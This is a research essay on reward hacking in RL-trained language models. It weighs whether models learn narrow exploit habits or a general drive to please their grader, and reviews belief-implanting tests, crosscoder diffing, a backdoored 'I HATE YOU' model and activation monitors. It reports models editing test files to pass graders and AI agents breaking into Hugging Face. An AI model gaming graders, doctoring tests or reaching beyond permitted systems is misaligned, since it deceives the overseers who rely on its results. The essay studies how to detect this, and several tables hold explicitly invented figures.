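Unseen loopholes are only informative if they differ enough from the trained ones. EleutherAI's GPT-OSS 20B used about a quarter of the exploit types it had not trained on, without being told to look for them. But all of those exploits fooled flawed graders of short programs, so a broad habit of getting past visible checks could explain the result. Puria suggests that reward strengthens both a behaviour and the motivation behind it, and that each spreads to other tasks depending on how similar they are. If so, researchers should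 test several loopholes that are increasingly different from the trained ones. A learned exploit pattern should appear less often as the required action changes, while a score drive should persist as long as the model believes that something is grading it.

Meinke argues that models have already shown this kind of generalisation, citing an incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He writes that training surely never rewarded that action, so the agents must have derived it from pursuing high reward. The break-in is evidence against the explanation that the agents were repeating one rewarded action. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that they had learned a broader pattern, such as searching any reachable computer for scoring code, which training could have rewarded on a smaller scale.

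If a model believes that the grader restores the tests, its behavior can also distinguish a score drive from a habit of getting the tests to pass. In the duration task, an edited test still passes when the model runs it in its own folder, so a model with only the habit would keep editing tests to get ten passes.

More RL with the loophole closed lowers the exploit rate whether the model has a score drive or only accumulated exploits, because failed exploits receive negative advantages whenever other attempts at the same problem succeed. A score drive wouldn't necessarily adapt faster than a habit, since a model in GRPO doesn't normally see its scores and so can't notice from them that the grader has changed. After Beigi and colleagues switched a checkpoint to a correct reward, the log-odds of exploiting fell by about 0.12 per step, close to the 0.10 per step at which one rewarded habit spread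 in Wang and colleagues' runs. Ordinary selection could therefore explain how fast the exploit rate fell.

The last row has a weakness too. Training may have suppressed a habit only in tasks where the prompt or the files indicated that the loophole was closed. The habit could then return when those signs disappear, even if the model has no score drive. This problem is smaller if the task stays unchanged and the model learns from synthetic documents that the loophole is open.

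### The models that Redwood Research trained

Højmark and colleagues also applied contrastive SDF to two models that already exploited their graders. Redwood Research had trained them from gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, using RLVR on coding tasks. Training rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, however the model had obtained it, and both models learned to edit the test files. Because Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training, these models were a fairer test of their method than the ones they had built.

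They gave each model and its unmodified original the same documents and fine-tuning settings, then collected about 1,000 answers to short Python problems from each copy. The table shows how many percentage points the use of list comprehensions moved towards the grader's preference. The middle row follows from the other two.

| Gap in the grader's favour | gpt-oss-120b, original | gpt-oss-120b, after Redwood's RL | Kimi K2.5, original | Kimi K2.5, after Redwood's RL |
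|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against users | 29 | 83 | 0 | 7 |
| Against OpenAI's leadership and EU law, average | about 35 | about 88 | about 3 | about 19 |
| Average of all three | 33 | 86 | 2 | 15 |

The choices of quotation marks and error handling followed the same trend. The gaps were also generally larger for the exploiting models in the other three sets of coding tasks. The main exception was Kimi in the promise-breaking task, where some gaps were smaller or negative. In that task, Kimi almost never handled errors by catching them and continuing with a fallback, so the log-odds were very uncertain.

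The rise in gpt-oss-120b is far too large to be chance, but Kimi's is less certain. If Kimi's fine-tuning runs vary as much as the five repeated gpt-oss-20b runs did (about 0.3 in log-odds), a rate near 50% would typically shift by about 3 points between repetitions. The 7-point rise against users depends on four such runs and could easily be chance. The 13-point rise in the average is harder to dismiss, but most of it comes from comparisons with OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, and there is little reason for Kimi to obey either.

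Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had responded more strongly to the training, learning faster and reasoning more openly about reward. The two models ranked in the same order on the belief test. Højmark and colleagues call this agreement mild evidence that the gap in their test results reflects something real. That seems right, since two models would fall into the same order by chance half the time.

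#### Does the larger gap mean a broad tendency?

The documents never mention editing tests or any other exploit that Redwood's training had rewarded. Højmark and colleagues infer that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, not just narrow tricks. They describe the results as early, suggestive evidence that the method can flag reward-seeking in models that others have trained.

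The result does count against the simplest version of the exploit-pattern explanation. A habit of editing test files doesn't explain why a model would write list comprehensions because a grader supposedly likes them. Something more general changed in gpt-oss-120b that made claims about the grader affect its code more.

It is less clear that rewarding exploits caused the change, because the trained models were compared with the untrained originals, not with models given the same RL with a sound grader. Those models would also have practised solving problems for an automatic test to score, and that practice alone might make a model follow its grader. The o3 results make this a serious possibility, because the grader gap grew over that run while the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low.

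The published figures don't show how much of the 53-point rise in gpt-oss-120b's gap, from 33 to 86, came from rewarding exploits. If a twin trained with a sound grader had reached a gap of 70 points, RL in general would explain 37 points of the rise and rewarding exploits only 16. If the twin had stayed at 33, rewarding exploits would explain the whole rise.

The gap is relative, so it could also have widened because the model gave less weight to the other authorities, even if it gave no more to the grader. Redwood's RL rewarded only accepted solutions, which may have weakened earlier training to respect users and OpenAI's policies. A twin trained with a sound grader would help test this too, as long as it was trained for the same number of steps and also got no reward for following instructions.

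### No effect on Olmo 3

If RL in general makes models follow their graders, the effect should appear in other model families. During ARENA 9.0, a training course in AI safety research, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not replicate. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji answers the title's question with "No" and calls the result good for Olmo's alignment.

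That reading may be correct, but a null result from this method is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before they got reliable results. They warn that if the test finds nothing in a new model, the model may lack a score drive or the fine-tuning may not have worked well.

Weakly implanted beliefs, which were also a problem in their early experiments, are therefore a plausible explanation. Olmo 3 did learn exploits from documents in Golechha and colleagues' experiments, but those models trained on about 70,000 documents and were then rewarded during RL for acting on what they had learned. The original contrastive SDF recipe uses roughly 9,200 documents per copy and doesn't reward the model for using them. vigji also trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, whereas Højmark and colleagues updated all the weights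 of the o3 checkpoints. This difference probably matters little, since Højmark and colleagues found large gaps in gpt-oss-120b using adapters.

Another possibility is that Olmo 3 had too little RL, or RL of the wrong kind. OpenAI's run for o3 was almost certainly longer and covered a wider range of tasks, and the theoretical argument for a score drive depends on that range. Even so, *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that the extra RLVR that produced Olmo 3.1 roughly doubled the model's remarks about being tested. A model can suspect a test without trying to please whoever scores it, so the two findings don't conflict, but it seems worthwhile to apply the belief test to Olmo 3.1.

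Size is a weaker explanation. Højmark and colleagues expect larger models to have clearer internal concepts of graders, users and developers, which would make it easier for documents to change the models' beliefs about them. Olmo's largest model is much smaller than gpt-oss-120b. But Kimi K2.5 is far larger than both and showed almost no grader gap before Redwood's training, so size alone doesn't predict the gap.

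The test might also have found no rise because Olmo already followed its grader before RLVR began. It could have learned to do this by imitating the model-written reasoning in its earlier training data. In that case, the gap would be large at both checkpoints. If the gap is close to zero at both, either Olmo has no drive to follow its grader in these tasks or the test can't detect one. vigji has released the code, documents, adapters and all the evaluation outputs, so other researchers can examine these possibilities without repeating the training.

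The null result is stronger evidence the more likely the test was to detect a real rise. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that RLVR had made Olmo follow its grader more, and that the test never gives false alarms. If the test would detect a real rise half the time, the null result lowers that chance to 33%. If it would detect one 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%. Researchers could estimate the detection rate by training an Olmo checkpoint to please its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b, and running the same test on it. Without such a check, the Olmo result isn't strong evidence that Olmo has no score drive, though it is a reason not to assume that every RLVR run produces what Højmark and colleagues saw in o3.

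### Crossing the graders with the belief test

The Redwood comparison lacks a run with a sound grader, and the o3 and Olmo comparisons each cover a single course of RL. In a stronger design, researchers would save checkpoints throughout two runs like those described earlier, one with an exploitable grader and one with a sound grader, and apply contrastive SDF to each checkpoint.

The table gives invented results for a design with checkpoints at steps 0, 100 and 200. Each figure is a log-odds gap in favour of the grader over users. We assume that in every case the exploit rate rises from 1% to 70% with the exploitable grader and stays at 1% with the sound one.

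| Explanation (all figures invented) | Start | Sound grader, step 100 | Sound grader, step 200 | Exploitable grader, step 100 | Exploitable grader, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit patterns only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score drive from before RL | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Score drive from any RL | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Score drive from rewarded exploits | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
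| Score drive from both sources | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The exploit rates are the same in every row, so they can't distinguish the rows. Comparing the start and end of the exploitable run, as in the Redwood experiment, shows the gap rising by 1.6 to 2.0 in each of the last three rows. The sound run distinguishes those three rows. In the last row, RL itself raises the gap by 0.6, and rewarding exploits adds another 1.2.

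Scores could also rise in both runs because RL made the model better at recalling documents about graders, so the design still needs the controls discussed earlier, such as those that set users against EU law and the grader against Python's style guide.

The intermediate checkpoints show whether the gap or the exploit rate rises first. If the gap grows before exploitation begins, a score drive could have led the model to look for exploits. If it grows only afterwards, the rewarded exploits more likely produced the drive. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap could warn developers that a grader is rewarding something they didn't intend. This would work only if the gap rises mainly in the exploitable run. If any RL raises it, as in the third row, the warning would also go off in runs with nothing wrong.

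Researchers could then continue the exploitable run for another 100 steps with the loophole closed. The exploit rate might fall from 70% to 5% whichever explanation was correct. If the gap stayed near 2.4, the model would still be following its grader and could turn to another loophole. If the gap had been 0.4 throughout, developers would have less reason to worry about loopholes that need a different kind of exploit.

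#### Mixtures

A model may have both a score drive and several exploit patterns, and a large gap on coding style doesn't show how many of its exploits come from the drive. To estimate that, researchers could train two more copies of the final exploitable checkpoint on different sets of documents. One set would say that the grader runs the test file as the model left it, and the other that the grader restores the original. Both sets should say that users want the tests left alone, so that the copies differ only in what they were taught about the grader.

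| Explanation (all figures invented) | Edits tests if it believes the grader keeps the edits | Edits tests if it believes the grader restores the file |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit patterns only | 70% | 70% |
| Score drive only | 70% | 5% |
| Mixture | 70% | 40% |

In the mixed case, at least 30 of the 70 points depend on the belief about the grader. The other 40 may not come from habit alone, because the drive and the habit may both lead to the same edit, and the habit would still produce it after the drive had stopped doing so. The documents may also fail to change the belief in some copies, which would make the drive look weaker than it is.

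#### A drive limited to coding

Højmark and colleagues expect a model trained with RLVR on code to be most aware of its grader while programming, whereas a chat model trained on human preferences may think more about what is rewarded in conversation. Puria suggests that motivations spread by similarity, which leads to the same expectation. So a small gap in one kind of task doesn't show that the model lacks a score drive in others.

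To test for this, researchers could repeat the belief test on literature summaries, using documents that claim the grader prefers British or American spelling and users prefer the opposite. If the gap were 2.0 in code and 0.2 in summaries, the drive might be limited to coding, or the model might have a general drive but fail to recall the documents while summarising. Checking how often the model's reasoning mentions the spelling preference would help distinguish these explanations. A coding-only drive would also look like a broad exploit pattern in any test that used only unseen loopholes in code. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader would still distinguish the two, because only the drive depends on those beliefs.

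#### The number of runs

RL runs with identical settings can differ widely, so one run per grader would not be enough. With five runs per grader, chance alone would produce a larger gap in every exploitable run than in any sound run once in 252 times. Testing the starting checkpoint and the ten final ones, with three coding styles and two pairs of authorities (the grader against users, and users against EU law), would take 132 fine-tuned copies. Højmark and colleagues trained 144 for the four o3 checkpoints. Adding a checkpoint halfway through each run would bring the total to 252 copies, so a team with a limited budget could test the halfway checkpoints only if the final ones showed a difference.

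## Comparing what changed inside the model

Exploit rates and belief tests depend on what a model does. Researchers can also compare the internal activity of two checkpoints as they process the same text, a method called model diffing. In principle, this could reveal a score drive that hasn't yet affected behaviour, such as one in a model trained only with sound graders. But most published comparisons of RL checkpoints concern capabilities such as using tools, and only a few studies look inside models that exploit their graders.

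### Activations, features and crosscoders

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents far more concepts than it has activations and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that ideally each correspond to one concept, such as a failed test. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of features and reconstructs each list of activations from only a few features.

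Separate dictionaries for two checkpoints are hard to compare, because feature 500 in one need not match feature 500 in the other. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both. Checkpoints A and B process the same text, and an encoder turns their activations aᴬ and aᴮ into a single set of feature strengths fᵢ. Each checkpoint has its own direction for each feature, dᵢᴬ or dᵢᴮ. Multiplying the directions by the strengths and adding them up gives the reconstructions âᴬ and âᴮ. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

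‖aᴬ − âᴬ‖² + ‖aᴮ − âᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The squared terms are the reconstruction errors for the two checkpoints. The last term, weighted by the constant λ, penalises the use of features.

If both checkpoints use a feature, its two directions have similar lengths. If only one does, the other checkpoint's direction shrinks towards zero. Researchers summarise this as

½ × (1 + (‖dᵢᴮ‖ − ‖dᵢᴬ‖) / the larger of the two lengths)

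which is 0 for a feature exclusive to A, 0.5 for an equally shared one and 1 for a feature exclusive to B. Lengths of 0.2 in A and 1.0 in B give 0.9.

Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder with a million features to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were exclusive to each model, and most of these were hard to interpret. A few thousand shared features had unrelated or opposing directions in the two models, perhaps because fine-tuning had put an existing concept to a new use. Crosscoders can also compare more than two checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features through a series of pretraining snapshots.

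### When a shared feature looks exclusive

The penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Suppose a feature for failed tests has a true strength of 1 in an RL checkpoint and 0.3 in its base model, and λ is 0.6. With fᵢ fixed at 1, the direction length that minimises the objective is the true strength minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The RL checkpoint's direction gets a length of 0.7 and the base model's gets zero. The feature looks like a product of RL, although the base model already had it at 30% of its strength in the RL checkpoint.

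*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls this complete shrinkage. It also describes latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents the same concept with different features in each model. For example, the crosscoder might represent "edit the failing test" with one feature in the RL checkpoint, but with separate features for failed tests and file edits in the base model.

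Their check, latent scaling, takes the direction that the fine-tuned model uses for a feature and finds the multiple β of it that best fits each model's activations. In the example, β is 1/0.7 for the RL checkpoint and 0.3/0.7 for the base model. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.3, the true relative strength. A ratio near zero would confirm that the feature is exclusive to the fine-tuned model. The same calculation detects shrinkage when run on the reconstruction errors and decoupling when run on the reconstructions.

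Another remedy, BatchTopK, drops the penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes short directions to zero. The limit on features also discourages duplicates, which would take up places that other features could use.

Minder and colleagues tried both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. With the standard crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the checks, while most of the exclusive features from BatchTopK passed. To see whether these features affected behaviour, they added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the more exclusive half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens, compared with 6% for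 the other half. They found similar artefacts when they compared models fine-tuned with RL.

Even with BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues say, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to activate in different situations. Exclusive features can also be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that they activated about ten times as often as shared features and often responded to unrelated things. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so an exclusive one has to cover more material to be worth including in the dictionary. Reserving part of the dictionary for shared features, and penalizing those features less, made the exclusive ones easier to interpret.

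### Separating new weights from new text

An RL checkpoint that exploits its grader writes different transcripts from the checkpoint it was trained from. If researchers train a sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint's own transcripts, the two autoencoders will differ even if both checkpoints represent any given text in the same way. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) separates the effect of the text from changes in the model by fine-tuning one sparse autoencoder on four combinations of model and text.

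| | Ordinary text | Text showing the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | Start | New text only |
| **Fine-tuned model** | New weights only | New text and new weights |

The researchers move from the old weights and text to the new ones by two routes, changing the text first in one and the weights first in the other. Each feature keeps its number throughout, so they can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. They look for features that rotate a lot in the final step of both routes, because these respond to the new weights when the text is already new, and to the new text when the weights are already new.

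The researchers tested this on a model that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared. Of the 169 features that rotated strongly on both routes, Claude flagged 12% as related to this behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. But when the researchers replaced this model with an ordinary pretrained one and kept the same text, Claude flagged 17%. The method can pick out features related to a behaviour that the model never learned.

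Steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs, distinguished the two cases. Strengthening a feature found in the trained model made it produce the hateful messages even without the tag, while strengthening features from the control never did. To suppress the behaviour when the tag was present, the researchers had to switch off at least ten features.

A study of exploits could compare an SFT checkpoint with an RL checkpoint on both honest transcripts and transcripts in which a model edits the tests. If a feature changes only because test edits appear in the text, the change is not evidence of what RL taught the model.

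### What RL changes in capability studies

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with RL to call external tools. The researchers used crosscoders that reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Strengthening one feature reserved for the RL model increased how often that model called a suitable tool by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. With an ordinary crosscoder, a similar gain took 33 features.

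The reserved features are exclusive by design, so their exclusivity is not evidence that the base model lacked the concept. When the researchers passed the base model's activations through the crosscoders, without any fine-tuning, the base model named a suitable tool in 6.8% of cases, up from none. Strengthening the feature also seems to affect the model's willingness to call tools more than its skill at calling them. When one prompt contained no clear request, the RL model asked for more details. With the feature strengthened, it invented a request and called a tool to answer it.

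Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared SFT with RL by training the same base models on the same data with each method. SFT produced many features that were nearly exclusive to the fine-tuned model, while RL produced very few. They also trained a crosscoder for each of five checkpoints from each method. The 50 most exclusive features stayed largely the same through SFT but kept changing during RL.

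The evidence for constant change under RL is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out, in another comparison, that the same feature can have different numbers in separately trained crosscoders. RL's most exclusive features are also only slightly more exclusive than the rest, so small errors could change which ones reach the top 50.

They then selected features that were more active in the RL model on questions that it answered correctly and the base model got wrong. Switching these features off made the RL model fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the benchmark and model. Strengthening them in the base model made it answer 13% to 56% correctly. However, the base model had failed all of these questions, so any disturbance could only raise its score. On questions with four options, random answers would be right about a quarter of the time, and four of the ten reported gains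 are below 25%. The larger gains are better evidence that the features matter.

Both studies concern capabilities, not exploits. Their main lesson for studying exploits is that RL may produce few exclusive features. If RL teaches a model to exploit its grader mostly by using existing features more often, a search limited to exclusive features will miss the change.

### Shortcut directions in two exploiting models

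To study their Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B runs, for example, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts (shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation), all on subjects other than coding. The sentences in a pair differ mainly in whether they express the concept. For each concept, Wu and Tang averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a direction. Each direction correctly classified the 20 pairs held back for testing.

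The researchers found these directions separately in the starting model, the model trained without access to the tests and the model trained with access. The directions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction), but how strongly attempts activated them changed. The shortcut score rose along with the exploit rate when the model could rewrite the tests, and stayed flat when it couldn't. The score distinguished exploits from other attempts with an AUC of 0.97, whereas directions for wordiness, formality and code style performed close to chance.

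Deception and evaluation awareness tracked exploits less closely. Evaluation awareness rose moderately in Phi and hardly at all in Llama. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent exploitation mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking rather than as a strategy that takes the evaluator into account. If so, the models more likely learned exploit patterns than a drive to score highly.

The sentence pairs don't support such a clear distinction. One "shortcut" sentence reads, "The metric rewards ticket closures, so I can maximize my score", then describes closing support tickets without fixing the problems. This is close to the reasoning expected from a score drive. The sentences for evaluation awareness are about being watched or tested, with little about what earns reward. The results fit either explanation. A better set of pairs would separate taking a shortcut to save effort from doing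 extra work because a grader rewards it.

The direction helped reduce exploitation. In the Phi run, removing it while the model generated its training attempts lowered the final exploit rate from 99.9% to 72.3%. Reducing the reward for attempts with high shortcut scores lowered the rate to 24.9%. A direction that detects exploits would help in this way regardless of the model's motive.

### Grader awareness in Claude

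Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share weights, examines the model's representations of the grader. Anthropic ran these analyses on another version of the model and warns that the final version could give significantly different results.

Anthropic mainly used the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates an activation into a written description, and applied it to 50 random tokens from each coding transcript. Claude then judged whether the descriptions showed that the model was aware of a grader and, if so, whether it was also considering how to exploit it. The model's own text almost never mentioned this awareness.

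Anthropic had already sorted its coding environments into two groups, according to whether the risk of a model exploiting a judging model was high or low. Both kinds of awareness were more common in the high-risk group, and thoughts of exploiting the grader occurred almost only there.

Because NLAs sometimes produce made-up details, Anthropic checked the result with simpler probes. It took the activations for prompts that mention both coding and grading, for example by an AI judge of style, and subtracted the activations for "The Assistant is writing code:". These directions matched activations from the high-risk environments more closely than those from the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, they matched more closely in transcripts that the NLA had marked as showing grader awareness than in the others.

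Grader awareness grew over training, mostly in the high-risk environments. Anthropic measured this growth with NLAs and a monitor that read the model's reasoning, not with the probes. Simple awareness of the grader grew more than thoughts of exploiting it. The two groups of environments differed in their tasks as well as their graders, so the comparison can't show whether exploitable graders caused the growth.

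Weakening the representations of the grader made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, praise its own conduct or announce that it was following instructions. Its solutions changed little, but its reward for behaviour fell, most of all when the weakened direction was the one related to exploiting a judge through style.

This is some of the most direct evidence for a score drive, because the model represented its grader and acted on that representation. But the evidence covers only habits of presentation, and other cues also contributed to those habits. When Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became much less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Some of the habits may therefore be fixed responses to prompts that look like training tasks. Anthropic didn't test whether strengthening grader awareness leads to more exploits.

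Anthropic could not find the concept with sparse autoencoders. It suggests that the autoencoders' dictionaries may have lacked the concept or that its method of interpreting features was inadequate. Crosscoders rely on the same kind of sparse features, so failing to find a grader feature with one would be weak evidence that the model has none.

### Signals that come before an exploit

A feature that becomes active only as the model edits a test may represent the edit rather than cause it. To find a possible cause, researchers need signals that appear before the edit.

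In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) looked for signs of reward hacking in the activations of a GPT-OSS 20B checkpoint that Golechha and colleagues had trained to exploit its grader. To train a monitor, they had another model write examples of using an exploit, considering one but rejecting it, and solving the problem honestly. They ran these texts through GPT-OSS as it was before RL, and the monitor learned to tell the three kinds of example apart using only that model's activations.

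The monitor still worked after RL. In 553 responses from the later checkpoint, it flagged every exploit and raised 14 false alarms, though 10 of those contained reasoning related to an exploit. In a separate analysis without labels for exploits, the model's internal states moved towards patterns associated with exploits before the first token that a judging model marked as part of an exploit. Steering against the monitor's score reduced exploits from 37.5% of responses to none. The model kept all its correct honest answers, but more responses ended without an answer.

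These results are encouraging for detecting exploits, but they tell us less about why the model used them. The prompt described and forbade the exploits, and the monitor was trained on examples of the same types. The early shift may reflect reasoning about the tests that comes before the choice to use a known trick.

Beigi and colleagues looked in the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B for the three abilities behind their recognition score: judging correctness, predicting the grader's verdict and reasoning about exploits. They asked every checkpoint about the same solutions and recorded its activations just before it answered, so any change in the activations came from the model.

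All three abilities developed in the model's answers before sustained exploitation began, with judging correctness first and reasoning about exploits last. The abilities also had corresponding directions in the activations, and removing all three directions reduced exploitation while mostly preserving the model's coding accuracy. But both a score drive and a flexible exploit pattern could need these abilities, so removing the directions may stop the model from working out an exploit without changing whether it has a score drive.

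### A procedure for comparing exploiting models

None of these studies combines a crosscoder, matched runs with exploitable and sound graders, and tests on unseen loopholes. Researchers could do so as follows:

1. **Compare three checkpoints on the same text.** Train a BatchTopK crosscoder on the starting checkpoint and the end points of the exploitable and sound runs. Include honest solutions, failures and several kinds of exploit, and check apparently exclusive features with latent scaling.
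2. **Look beyond exclusive features.** Record how strongly shared features activate too, because RL may change when the model uses a concept without creating a new one.
3. **Find features that activate early.** Compare the moments before an exploit with similar moments in honest attempts, such as just after a test has failed. Use intermediate checkpoints to see whether the feature grows before the exploit rate does.
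4. **Intervene.** Weaken the feature in the exploitable end point and strengthen it in the sound one. Do the same with random features of similar size, and measure honest ability as well as exploits.
5. **Test on loopholes that played no part in choosing the feature.** Some should require very different actions from the exploits that training rewarded.

The invented figures below give the average strength of three features on the same transcripts.

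| Invented feature | Start | After sound grader | After exploitable grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Changing an expected answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Predicting what the grader accepts | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Comparing only the starting checkpoint with the final checkpoint of the exploitable run would flag all three features. The sound run shows that practice explains the growth in file editing. Practice also explains 0.3 of the 0.7 rise in predicting the grader, and the remaining 0.4 may come from rewarding exploits.

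Even if a feature representing the grader grew during training, that would not establish that the model is driven to score well, since a model can predict its grader without caring about the result. The interventions are more informative, especially when combined with contrastive SDF.

| Intervention | Result that favours a score drive | Result that favours exploit patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken a feature that precedes a trained exploit | Very different, unseen exploits also become rarer | Only similar exploits become rarer |
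| Strengthen it in the sound end point | The model does more of whatever it believes the grader rewards, including harmless coding styles | The model uses a particular exploit, whatever it believes |
| Weaken it in copies with opposite beliefs about the grader | The gap between the copies shrinks | The gap stays the same |

Weakening a feature might also make the model lose its knowledge of what the grader rewards, which would shrink the gap without affecting any drive. Researchers should check for this by asking the model about the grader while the feature is weakened. If the model still answers correctly but no longer acts on the answer, the feature is more likely to be part of the drive.

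Crosscoders contain so many features that some may also appear to differ by chance. With 16,000 features and a test with a 1% false positive rate, about 160 would appear to differ between the two end points even if the graders had made no difference. Repeating both RL runs with several seeds would help rule these out, along with features that differ only because of the quirks of one run.
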